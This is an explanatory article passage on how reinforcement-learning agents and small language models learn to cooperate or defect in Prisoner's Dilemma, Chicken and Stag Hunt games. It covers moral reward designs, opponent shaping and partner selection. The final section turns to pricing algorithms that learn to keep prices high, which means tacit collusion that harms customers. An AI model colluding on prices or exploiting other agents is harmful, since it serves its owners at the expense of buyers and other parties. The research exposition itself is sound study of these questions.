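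All six use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The specific method is Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward of each action in each situation. Here, the situation is the pair of moves from the previous round. There are four such pairs and two actions, so each agent keeps eight estimates. After every round, it updates one of them:

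Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this formula, s is the situation before the round, a is the agent's action, r is its reward and s′ is the new situation. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the higher of the agent's two estimates for the new situation. The discount factor γ (0.9) determines how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α (0.01) determines how far each update moves the estimate. All estimates start at zero, so if two selfish agents cooperate in the first round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each raises its estimate for that choice to 0.01 × 3 = 0.03.

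An agent that always chose the action with the higher estimate might never discover that the other action was better. The agents therefore began by choosing entirely at random, then did so less and less often over 10,000 rounds until they relied only on their estimates. Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each pair in each game and recorded the moves in the final round.

The types differ only in the reward r:

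- The selfish agent receives its own payoff.
- The utilitarian agent receives the sum of both payoffs.
- The deontological agent, which follows a rule, loses 5 points if it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. Otherwise it receives 0.
- The equality agent receives 1 − |own payoff − other's payoff| / (own payoff + other's payoff), which is 1 when the payoffs are equal.
- The kindness agent receives 5 points for cooperating and 0 for defecting.
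- The mixed agent receives half the equality reward, plus half a point if it cooperates.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these formulas give the following rewards:

| Agent's reward | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | −5 or 0 | −5 or 0 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
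| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The researchers measured the results for society by the joint payoff, the equality score from the formula above, and the lower of the two payoffs in each round. They added up each measure over all 10,000 rounds, including the early ones in which the agents were mostly experimenting.

### How the selfish agents did

The table below gives the main results for the final round. "Cooperative agents" are the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed types, which behaved almost identically.

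| Pair | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | Both defect: 100% | Both cooperate: 21% | Both defect: 36% |
| Selfish and cooperative | Only the selfish agent defects: 100% | Only the selfish agent defects: 56–57% | Only the selfish agent defects: up to 43% |
| Two cooperative agents | Both cooperate: 100% | Both cooperate: 100% | Both cooperate: 100% |
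| Selfish and equality | Both defect: 100% | Both cooperate: 34% | Both defect: 42% |
| Two equality agents | Both defect: 50% | Both defect: 40% | Both defect: 48% |

The selfish agents' results broadly match the simple calculation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of selfish agents always ended in mutual defection. In Chicken, both defected in no more than a quarter of runs, and more than half ended with one cooperating and the other defecting. Results in the Stag Hunt were divided, as we would expect when the outcome depends on how the players start.

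Two selfish agents also had a cooperative equilibrium available to them in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One round of memory is enough to follow grim trigger, and if both agents did so, neither would gain by defecting, because γ is well above the threshold of 1/2. They probably missed this equilibrium because they learned to defect before their moves influenced each other. While Ben is still choosing at random, Ada's move has no effect on what he does next, and defecting earns her an extra point every time. By the time Ben's behaviour depends on hers, both have learned to defect.

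But this can't be the whole explanation, because according to the appendix of *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas*, the selfish agent also learned to defect in every run against a fixed tit-for-tat program, which responds to its partner from the start. With γ at 0.9, constant cooperation earns more against tit-for-tat than constant defection, just as it does against grim trigger, so the selfish agent failed to maximize even its own reward. Its defection therefore reflects a weakness of the learning procedure as well as the incentive to defect. Other learners have learned to cooperate when rewarded only with game payoffs.

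The results also depend on how much the agents experiment. When the agents chose at random in 5% of rounds throughout, two selfish agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma ended in mutual defection in only a third of runs. In the rest, one exploited the other. Two utilitarian agents reached each of the four possible outcomes in about a quarter of runs, even though cooperation always brought them more reward. The researchers found that the agents got stuck on whatever had worked early on.

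In the Stag Hunt, a selfish agent does best by cooperating with a partner who always cooperates. It learned to do so in every run against a fixed program that always cooperated, but in only slightly more than 55% of runs against moral agents that learned to cooperate. Early experience may also explain this difference. The moral agents started by choosing at random, and when a partner cooperates with probability q = 1/2, the gain from cooperating (2q − 1) is zero. The selfish agent therefore had little to guide it at first, and in many runs it seems to have settled on defection before its partner became reliable. It then earned 1 point less per round than it would have by cooperating, and its partner earned 4 less.

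### Cooperative but easy to exploit

The four cooperative types reached mutual cooperation with one another in every run of every game. They also produced the best results on all three measures, but they could not defend themselves against a selfish partner.

Their rewards explain both results. The utilitarian agent's gain from cooperating is the effect on its own payoff plus the effect on its partner's, which comes to 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 5 − 4q in Chicken and 1 + 4q in the Stag Hunt. This gain is positive whatever the partner does, so the agent cooperates even with a partner who always defects. The two players then get 5 points in total instead of 4, although the agent gets only 1 of them. The kindness agent's reward does not depend on payoffs.

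The deontological agent follows a rule of reciprocity that only forbids defecting against someone who has just cooperated. Against a defector, both choices bring a reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to defect in return. When it played a fixed program that always defected, it ended in mutual defection in half the runs, more or less by accident. Against a selfish learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it ended up cooperating with a defector in every run. Tennant and colleagues suggest testing agents with other norms, such as one that punishes defectors by defecting in return.

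In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each pairing of cooperative and selfish agents ends with the same payoffs as the matching pair of moves in the original table. If each owner cares only about their own agent's points, choosing whether to build a moral or a selfish agent is therefore itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each owner does better with the selfish one.

### Why the equality agent did worse

The equality agent receives the full reward of 1 when both players cooperate or both defect, because their payoffs are then equal. Its gain from cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.6(2q − 1), which has the same form as a selfish player's gain in the Stag Hunt. The agent does best by choosing the action its partner is more likely to choose.

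The equality formula protects an agent from exploitation. Against a selfish agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equality agent learned to defect every time, so each got 2 points. But the formula ranks mutual defection, at 2 points each, as highly as mutual cooperation, at 3 points each, so two equality agents have no reason to prefer cooperation. They ended up defecting together in half the runs, and more practice would not necessarily help them.

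The equality agent also exploited the cooperative types in 15–20% of runs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This did not serve its goal, because one-sided defection gives it a reward of only 0.4. Over the last 20 moves of its games with the utilitarian agent, it defected every time in 9% of runs and alternated between cooperation and defection in another 11%.

The equality agent's estimates had not yet settled after 10,000 rounds. When the game was extended to 50,000 rounds, the agent always cooperated with the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents. Its slow progress makes sense, because it can't match a partner who is choosing at random. Cooperating brings more equality than defecting only as the partner becomes predictable. As a result, the equality agent produced less equality over 10,000 rounds than the other moral types did.

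Combining equality with kindness did not produce an agent with the advantages of both. With equal weights, the mixed agent gets 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and only 0.5 for defecting, so a selfish partner can exploit it as easily as the kindness agent. It defended itself only when the weight on equality exceeded 0.8, and then it behaved like a pure equality agent.

Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are very simplified versions of ethical systems. Few people who value equality would be as happy with everyone doing badly as with everyone doing well. The result is a reason for caution about this formula, and about judging a reward by its name, more than about equality as a moral aim.

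### How much concern is enough

The utilitarian agent gives its partner's payoff as much weight as its own. A smaller weight would also be enough to make it cooperate. Suppose Ada adds w times Ben's payoff to hers. Her gain from cooperating is then:

- Prisoner's Dilemma: −1 + 2w
- Chicken: (1 − 2q) + w(4 − 2q)
- Stag Hunt: (2q − 1) + w(2 + 2q)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain is positive when w is above 1/2, so Ada then does better by cooperating whatever Ben does. If both players care this much, the dilemma disappears. The threshold is the same in the other two games. Ada's gain is smallest when q = 1 in Chicken and when q = 0 in the Stag Hunt, and in both cases it is −1 + 2w. For other payoffs, the threshold is the larger of (T − R)/(R − S) and (P − S)/(T − P). Each fraction is what a cooperator gives up divided by what the other player gains.

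In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a weight below 1/2 slows the learners down, but they still end up defecting, because even at w = 0.49 the gain from cooperating is −0.02. In the Stag Hunt, a weight of 1/4 makes the gain 2.5q − 0.5, so Ada cooperates if she expects Ben to do so more than 20% of the time, instead of more than 50%. Two memoryless learners that start at random then reach mutual cooperation 92% of the time, instead of half the time. In Chicken, the same weight still leaves one player cooperating and the other defecting, unless both start with exactly the same probability of cooperating.

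Mutual cooperation requires both players to care about each other's payoffs. If only Ada's weight is above 1/2, she cooperates and Ben defects, which leaves her with 1 point. Increasing her concern further does not help her, because Ben still has too little concern for her to cooperate.

### Caring and sharing

The same threshold applies to the payoff-sharing contracts of Willis and colleagues. If Ada keeps a share s of her own payoff and receives a share 1 − s of Ben's, his payoff counts (1 − s)/s times as much to her as her own. In the standard tables, the break-even share to give away is a third, so s is 2/3 and the weight is 1/2. Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level of a game as the largest share of their own payoffs that players can keep with cooperation still dominant. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), cooperating lowers a player's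 own payoff by 1 point and raises the other's by 3. A weight of 1/3 is therefore enough, and each player can keep three-quarters.

Caring and sharing differ in where the extra motive comes from. A designer can make an agent care by adding a term to its reward, but Willis and colleagues point out that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt such a reward. Under a sharing contract, players remain selfish and only redistribute the points they earn. If both cooperate in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, each gives away 1 point, receives 1 point, and still ends up with 3 points.

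How much concern for the other player a game requires also depends on what counts as solving it. In *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) use a related measure, the selfishness level, which is the smallest fraction of the joint payoff that we must add to each player's own payoff to make the best joint outcome an equilibrium. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, this fraction is 1, which amounts to the same weight of 1/2 on the other's payoff. In the Stag Hunt it is 0, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Willis and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring players to cooperate even if they expect the other to defect.

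With more than two players, how much of their payoffs players can keep depends on who shares with whom. In one three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator gives 3 points, split equally between the other two players. In another, the players form a ring and each cooperator gives all 3 points to the next player. If everyone shares equally with everyone else, players can keep three-fifths of their payoffs in both versions, but in the ring they can keep three-quarters if each shares only with the player who can help them.

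In 2025, Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level in computer games where seven agents move around a map. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave some in each patch. In Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans the river. The researchers first trained agents to maximise their own rewards, then gradually increased the share of its rewards that each agent gave away, split equally among the others. They started with selfish agents because cooperation that emerges from that unfavourable start is unlikely to be due to chance.

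The agents reached the best joint results when they kept about 29% of their rewards in Commons Harvest and about 25% in Clean Up. Each agent divided the rest among six others, so relative to its own reward, each other agent's reward counted about 0.4 in the first game and 0.5 in the second, close to the threshold in the two-player tables. In Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and got its reward entirely from what the others shared. Sharing rewards brought no improvement in a third game, which turned out not to be a social dilemma because the total reward was highest when one player defected.

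### Training a language model with moral rewards

A Q-learning agent with eight estimates can't apply what it has learned to a different game, but a language model might, because it receives the rules as text. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* with Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model. They chose it partly because models of this size can run on personal devices.

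The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. In each prompt, the researchers gave it the payoff table and the previous round's moves, and asked which action it would take to get the highest score. They did not name the game, and they labelled the choices "action1" and "action2", to make the model less likely to repeat what it had read about the Prisoner's Dilemma. They trained the model for 1,000 episodes with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Its opponent was either tit-for-tat or another copy of the model that was also learning. The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds.

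Four rewards were compared: the game's own payoffs, a utilitarian reward (the sum of both players' payoffs), a deontological reward (a loss of 3 points for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated), and the game's payoffs combined with the deontological penalty. The model lost 6 points for any answer other than the two permitted labels.

When trained on game payoffs, the model learned to defect against tit-for-tat. Like the selfish Q-learner, it did poorly in the long run, because mutual defection pays 1 point per round and mutual cooperation pays 3. With the utilitarian reward, it learned to cooperate. With the deontological reward, it quickly learned not to defect against a cooperator, and it also cooperated more in general, which the reward did not require. With the combined reward, it cooperated about as often as it defected, but still avoided defecting against cooperators.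 Training two models together gave similar results, with slightly more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

The researchers also trained models on game payoffs for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. This partly reversed the selfish behaviour, and in later tests these models behaved much like those trained only on moral rewards. A learned selfish strategy is therefore not necessarily permanent, at least in a game this simple.

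### How far the behaviour carried over

To see whether the models had learned something more general, Tennant and colleagues had them play four other matrix games against an opponent that moved at random. They also renamed the actions "action3" and "action4". For each game, they measured how far the model's moral reward fell short of the highest it could have earned.

The deontological models did very well by this measure. In all the games, they almost never defected against an opponent who had just cooperated, though they mostly defected after a defection. The utilitarian models did less well by their own standard, because they cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. In one of the games, two players get 1 point each if both choose the action labelled as cooperation, 4 each if both choose the other action, and nothing if their choices differ. Maximising the total requires both players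 to choose the other action, but the utilitarian models kept cooperating. They had learned which action produced the highest total in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but apparently had not learned to maximise the total in other games.

Mutual cooperation also fails to maximize the joint payoff in their version of Chicken (R = 2, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0). The players get 5 in total if one defects and 4 if both cooperate, so the game violates the condition 2R > T + S. A player who always cooperates still produces a good joint payoff against a random opponent, who defects half the time. All the trained models scored better on the utilitarian measure in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A good score in a new game therefore does not show that a model has adapted its choices to the new payoffs.

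Two further tests cast doubt on whether the models had learned general principles. When the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish models looked moral and vice versa, because each still chose the label it had learned. When they used new labels but reversed both the rows and the columns of the table, the selfish models again cooperated more than the moral ones. They seem to have learned to choose a particular position in the table. Reordering only the rows or only the columns made little difference.

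When the researchers gave the payoffs in sentences instead of a table, the models behaved much as before. They then used a prompt without payoffs, in which one action was to clean the house with a flatmate and the other was to wait for the flatmate to clean alone. The choices became closer to random, though models trained on game payoffs still leaned towards defection and those trained on moral rewards towards cooperation. The results were similar when the prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma and left the model to recall the payoffs.

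The training also affected the models' answers to prompts that had nothing to do with payoffs. When a prompt merely mentioned a game and asked the model to choose between "action3" and "action4", most of the trained models answered with one of these labels more than 80% of the time, often in a pattern that resembled their earlier training. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models' values may have carried over to games in general, or that the models may have learned to prefer the label with the lower number.

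*MoralReason* (2025), a later study of moral training for language models, argues that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the behaviour generalises. It also objects that the method rewards only the final choice, not the reasoning behind it. The first criticism seems right, and the tests with swapped labels and reversed tables support it. The experiment shows that a simple, explicit reward can change how a small model plays and that some of the change carries over to other payoff tables. It gives much less reason to expect the model to behave well in an actual shared flat.

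### Selfish, generous and reciprocal language models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used richer games and larger models than the 2023 study and found the same two problems: selfish agents do badly together, and others exploit generous agents. They trained models from several families to maximise their own rewards while playing against themselves. All the models ended up playing greedily, even though they cooperated more at the beginning in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

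In one of the games, two models divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one model and 1 point to the other, but neither knows at first which of them values the coins more. They exchange messages, then each requests a number of coins. If both honestly report what the coins are worth to them and leave the coins to the one that values them more, each averages 50 points per round. If both always request all the coins, they split them equally and average 27.5. The models trained on their own rewards reported their private information honestly but then requested all the coins.

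Models trained on the sum of both rewards, like the utilitarian agents, averaged 49.9 points with each other. Against a greedy model, they averaged 17.5 while the greedy model got 50.6.

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, which changes the learning rule instead of making the agent value the other player's reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens actions that turn out better than expected for the agent. Advantage Alignment adds a term that strengthens actions that benefit the other player if the agent has recently done well, and weakens them if it has done badly. The agent thus learns to return good treatment and to stop cooperating when it gets nothing back. The method therefore accounts for the link between the two players' behaviour, which an independent learner overlooks.

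In the coin game, models trained in this way averaged 41.6 points with each other. Against greedy models, they got 26.2 while their opponents got 30.0, so they lost far less than the generous models did. The researchers then kept the behaviour of one of these reciprocal models fixed and trained a new model against it, purely for the new model's own reward. The new model learned to cooperate because cooperation gave it a higher reward.

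Two of the method's eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a model from another family broke down and produced malformed output. The method also requires the other player's rewards during training, though not afterwards. A company can obtain these when it trains its own models against each other, but it could not expect a competitor to provide them.

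## Learning agents that come to cooperate through repeated play

Some Q-learners have learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though each received only its own payoffs, but the selfish Q-learners that Tennant and colleagues paired in 2023 always ended up defecting. To learn to cooperate, an agent has to discover that its last move affects its partner's next one, while the partner is still learning too.

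Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had Q-learners play against either tit-for-tat or another Q-learner. Every Q-learner that faced tit-for-tat found the best way to play against it, which the selfish agent of 2023 failed to do. Learning to play against another Q-learner was harder because its behaviour kept changing and nobody had designed it to encourage cooperation.

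The learners differed in how many past rounds they used and in how long they explored by trying actions at random. Some stored their estimates in a lookup table, others in a neural network that could in theory retain information from any earlier round. All had difficulty playing against another learner, but those with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best.

Memory makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it, because constant defection remains an equilibrium. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) showed that learners that remember one round can be drawn more strongly to that equilibrium than to a cooperative one.

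### How a Q-learner comes to value cooperation

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that Q-learners can move from always defecting to a cooperative strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and defects otherwise. In other words, the player repeats a move that earned R or T and changes one that earned P or S.

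If both players use this strategy and one defects, the defector gains T − R. In the next round both defect, so the defector gets R − P less than under mutual cooperation, and then both cooperate again. The strategy is therefore an equilibrium only if the discount factor γ is above (T − R)/(R − P). In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma this fraction is 1, so no discount factor is high enough. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, the fraction is 1/2.

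Take these second payoffs, with γ = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration. Ada and Ben have both just defected, and both start with these estimates of long-run reward:

| Previous round | If I cooperate | If I defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 15 | 16 |
| Both cooperated | 25 | 26 |

After a round with one cooperator and one defector, they also prefer to defect. So at first they always defect, and the process then runs as follows:

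1. Each gets 1 point per round. Constant defection is worth only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in the long run, so the estimate of 16 gradually sinks. After 19 rounds it drops below 15, and cooperating now looks better.
2. Both cooperate and get 3 points. The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection rises from 15 to about 16.1.
3. Both have now just cooperated, and they still prefer to defect in that situation (26 against 25). They defect, get 1 point each, and the 26 falls to just under 25.
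4. From now on, they cooperate both after mutual defection and after mutual cooperation. Constant cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, so the estimate of 25 can only rise, and they keep cooperating.

The learners try cooperation because their estimates of its value start high, and their estimate for defection falls below them. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection had started below 10, the estimate for defecting would never have fallen below it, and they would have defected forever. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must start above about 19.5, the expected value of alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If it starts lower, they get stuck in that alternation. The proof also sets upper limits on both estimates. Starting all estimates at zero, as in the 2023 study, does not encourage cooperation in this way.

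Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to learners that sometimes explore, showing that they reach cooperation with high probability if the exploration and learning rates are both small enough. In simulations with γ = 0.6, learners that took the less promising action 20% of the time never learned to cooperate. Neural networks were also tested, first practising against a random player and then playing against themselves while exploring less and less. They too moved from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift.

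The proof requires self-play, in which both players act on one shared set of estimates. Ada and Ben therefore switch to cooperation in the same round. If only Ada switched, she would get 0 points instead of 3 on her first attempt. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners also cooperate most of the time, but have not proved this.

### Separate learners that keep exploring

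Programs in a changing environment may need to explore indefinitely. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied two separate learners that do so. Such a pair never settles permanently on one strategy, because a run of unusual moves can always change which action looks better. The researchers therefore asked how much of the time the two cooperate.

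A strategy is harder to dislodge if its preferred action earns much more than the alternative. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, a player who cooperates once against constant defection loses 1 point. A player who departs from win-stay, lose-shift after mutual cooperation gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, a net loss of 2γ − 1, where γ is the discount factor. This loss is always less than 1, so constant defection is harder to dislodge at every discount factor, even though win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium when γ is above 1/2. If R rises to 3.5, the net loss becomes 2.5γ − 0.5, and win-stay, lose-shift is harder to dislodge when γ is above 0.6.

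Exploration raises this threshold. If each player chooses at random in a share ε of rounds, Meylahn and Schäfer predict that cooperation will predominate when

γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)]}.

When R = 3.5 and the players choose at random in 10% of rounds, γ must be above 0.77 for cooperation to predominate. At 20%, the threshold is slightly above 1, so cooperation should not predominate however much the players value the future.

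The formula is a rule of thumb based on average behaviour. To test it, the researchers simulated 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. Its predictions scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5.

Starting values eventually stopped mattering if the learning and exploration rates were high enough. But at one round per second, 200 million rounds would take more than six years, so two programs in actual use might stop playing long before then.

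### How much the settings matter

In most simulations, exploration fades until the learners settle on fixed strategies. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, used this approach with two separate Q-learners and compared them with people playing the same games. The payoffs were S = 12, P = 25 and T = 50, with three values of R. For the human players, γ was the chance of another round. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves, with the human figure in brackets.

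| Discount factor | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 (8) | 0 (21) | 3 (45) |
| 0.75 | 0 (19) | 0 (60) | 31 (68) |
| 0.90 | 9 (36) | 39 (80) | 66 (89) |
| 0.95 | 38 (52) | 55 (83) | 60 (88) |

People and the programs both generally cooperated more when cooperation had a higher payoff or future rounds mattered more. People cooperated more than the programs in all twelve games, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight.

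Even when R was 48, many pairs of programs cooperated only half the time. They had learned to cooperate only after mutual defection, so they alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, the same pattern Ada and Ben can get stuck in. This is not an equilibrium, because a player could do better by defecting when the other cooperates. The human players mostly used tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

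The programs' results also depended on settings outside the payoff table. Kasberger and colleagues raised the average number of times a learner tried each action in each situation purely by chance from 20 to 1,000. With R = 40 and γ = 0.95, this increased cooperation from 55% to about 85%, slightly above the human rate. With γ = 0.9, the same change reduced it from 39% to about 20%. In the four games most favourable to cooperation, about 70% of learners always defected at the lowest learning rate, but only about 20% did at the next one up. A longer memory had no consistent effect, unlike in Sandholm and Crites's experiments.

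These results make it hard to say whether exploration is good for cooperation. Learners that explore for longer before settling down probably estimate payoffs more accurately. This helps if cooperation is clearly profitable, but it can also end cooperation that began with a lucky misjudgement. Exploration that never stops disrupts cooperation, but it can also restore it. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players' choices affect their environment. Without exploration, players who cared enough about the future could keep cooperating but did not reliably recover after a collapse. Exploration helped them recover, but weak exploration led to cooperation from only about half of the possible starting strategies.

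### Anticipating how the other player learns

All these learners treat their partner as part of their surroundings. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which an agent accounts for how its own behaviour affects what the other player learns.

Let a and b be numbers that describe Ada's and Ben's strategies, and V_A and V_B their long-run payoffs. An ordinary gradient learner changes a in proportion to ∂V_A/∂a, the effect on its own payoff if b stays the same. LOLA adds a second term:

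∂V_A/∂a + η · (∂V_A/∂b) · (∂²V_B/∂a∂b)

Here η is the size of Ben's learning steps. The factor ∂V_A/∂b is how much Ada gains when b rises, and the last factor is how much a change in her strategy alters the direction of Ben's learning. Ada can use their product to work out whether she can profit by changing that direction.

When the agents have no memory of earlier rounds, the extra term has no effect in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, because Ada cannot influence what Ben learns. Suppose instead that Ada is more likely to cooperate after Ben cooperates than after he defects, by a difference in probability of r. Ben still loses 1 point by cooperating, but he raises his chance of receiving 2 points in the next round, so his net gain from cooperating is −1 + 2γr. With γ = 0.9, this is positive when r is above about 0.56.

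If Ben does not yet respond to Ada's moves, an ordinary learner in her place would lower r, because each extra act of cooperation loses her a point. LOLA's extra term pushes r up, because a more reciprocal Ada makes Ben learn to cooperate, and his cooperation gains her 2 points. If Ben's learning steps are large enough, this gain outweighs the loss. The rule favours reciprocity over unconditional cooperation, which would give Ben no reason to learn to cooperate.

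*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat when they played each other, which surprised the researchers. But LOLA looks only a short way ahead, which *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) calls "myopic". M-FOS, a successor from 2022, instead treats the other player's whole course of learning as a longer game and learns how to influence that learning.

LOLA also needs access to the other player's internal parameters. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to having full access to someone's private information. In their alternative, each agent treats the last round's outcome as if it will repeat several times. An exploited agent then quickly starts defecting, so exploiting it no longer brings a gain, and the agents in effect choose between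 mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Their agents learned to cooperate in several matrix games.

Recent methods need less information about the other player. Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues used to train language models to reciprocate, replaces the other player's parameters with estimates of how much each action benefits that player. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) notes that the method also works with more than two agents and when each agent sees only part of the situation.

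In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a computer to search for the learning rule itself. Their method, DUOS, trains a neural network whose inputs are an agent's own payoff table and its record of both players' moves and its own rewards. After each match, the network adjusts how likely the agent is to cooperate in each situation. After training, it does not use the other player's rewards, parameters or learning rule. In tournaments that included the three basic social dilemmas, DUOS had the highest average score, ahead of methods with access to such information. It also scored highest when playing itself.

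The rule's training was less self-interested than its use. In about 40% of the initial training games, it played a copy of itself, and the researchers credited each player with the average of both players' payoffs. Against other opponents, only its own payoff counted. The averaging directly rewarded mutual cooperation between copies, so the rule's success in self-play does not show that purely selfish training would produce the same result. Lee and colleagues note that methods of this kind can also exploit other learners.

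### Choosing a partner

In the basic matrix game, players can respond to a defector only by changing their own move. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) also let them choose whom to play. At the start of each round, every agent saw what the others had done in their last game and picked a partner, who could not refuse. The two then played a Prisoner's Dilemma once, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. The agents used Q-learning and received only their own payoffs.

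Agents paired at random quickly learned to defect and never stopped. Agents that could choose their partners also defected at first, because they had not yet learned to choose well. After about 2,500 episodes, they were picking partners who had cooperated and exploiting them. But cooperators played more games because they were chosen more often, and some agents learned to defect against known exploiters. From about 7,500 episodes, mutual cooperation rose steadily as tit-for-tat spread, and by about 15,000 it was the most common outcome.

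An agent that nobody else chooses plays only the game it starts, and can earn at most 4 points per round. A cooperator that one other agent chooses plays two games and earns 6 points if both partners cooperate. A good reputation can therefore earn an agent more than a successful defection.

This depends on the lowest payoff being 0, which means an agent never loses by being chosen, even if its partner exploits it. Subtracting 4 points from every cell would leave the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma unchanged, but each extra game would then bring a loss or at best nothing, and agents would do better by making others less likely to choose them. A higher exploration rate sped up the early phases but reduced cooperation overall, while too low a rate kept the agents from reaching the cooperative phase.

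### Meeting someone new

Most of these agents learned with the same partner throughout. Kasberger and colleagues also put learners in groups of ten, where they changed partners at random after each repeated game. In these groups, cooperation stayed below 10% unless γ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Fixed partners had cooperated 66% of the time with γ = 0.9 and R = 48. Most of the cooperation in the groups relied on grim trigger. Training also took longer in the larger groups, which may explain part of the difference.

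Agents that have learned to cooperate may still fail to do so with a stranger, because the two may have learned different ways of cooperating. Suppose Ada has learned win-stay, lose-shift and Ben has learned tit-for-tat, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. If they start by cooperating, they continue. But if Ben defects once by mistake, Ada defects in the next round while Ben copies her earlier cooperation. Then both defect, then Ada cooperates while Ben defects, and the cycle repeats. Each averages 1.67 points per round instead of 3. If both used win-stay, lose-shift, they would return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection.

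Ada does even worse against a player who always defects. She alternates between cooperating and defecting, and averages 0.5 points to the defector's 2.5. Du and colleagues therefore treat cooperation with unfamiliar partners as a separate problem. An agent must reciprocate with partners willing to cooperate, resist exploitation by others, and adapt to conventions it has not met before. They consider exposing agents to enough kinds of behaviour during training to be a central difficulty.

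Lerer and Peysakhovich built reciprocity into their agent rather than relying on it to emerge. The agent learns one strategy that maximises the joint payoff and another that maximises its own. With a stranger, it starts with the cooperative strategy and tracks how much the other player gains by departing from cooperation. If the total passes a threshold, the agent defects until the other player has lost more than they gained, then returns to cooperation. They proved that under certain conditions, the other player does best by cooperating whenever the agent does.

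The designer still has to decide what counts as cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich define it by the joint payoff but acknowledge that people also care about how that payoff is divided. In the RAND experiment, their agent would have punished Alchian, as Williams did, for trying to even out the totals.

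## Pricing algorithms: when cooperation between two players harms everyone else

Researchers who study learning agents in social dilemmas usually count cooperation as a success because it raises the two players' joint payoff. But when the players are competing sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high, so their customers pay more.

### Two shops and their customers

Suppose two shops sell the same product and have no costs. Each can charge 10 or 6 euros. At a price of 10 there are 100 buyers a day, and at 6 there are 120. Everyone buys from the cheaper shop, and if the prices are equal, each shop gets half the buyers.

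| First shop's profit, second shop's profit | Second charges 10 | Second charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **First charges 10** | 500, 500 | 0, 720 |
| **First charges 6** | 720, 0 | 360, 360 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 500, S = 0, T = 720 and P = 360, where cooperating means charging the high price. If the shops compete every day, grim trigger can sustain that price when the chance of another round is at least (720 − 500)/(720 − 360), about 0.61.

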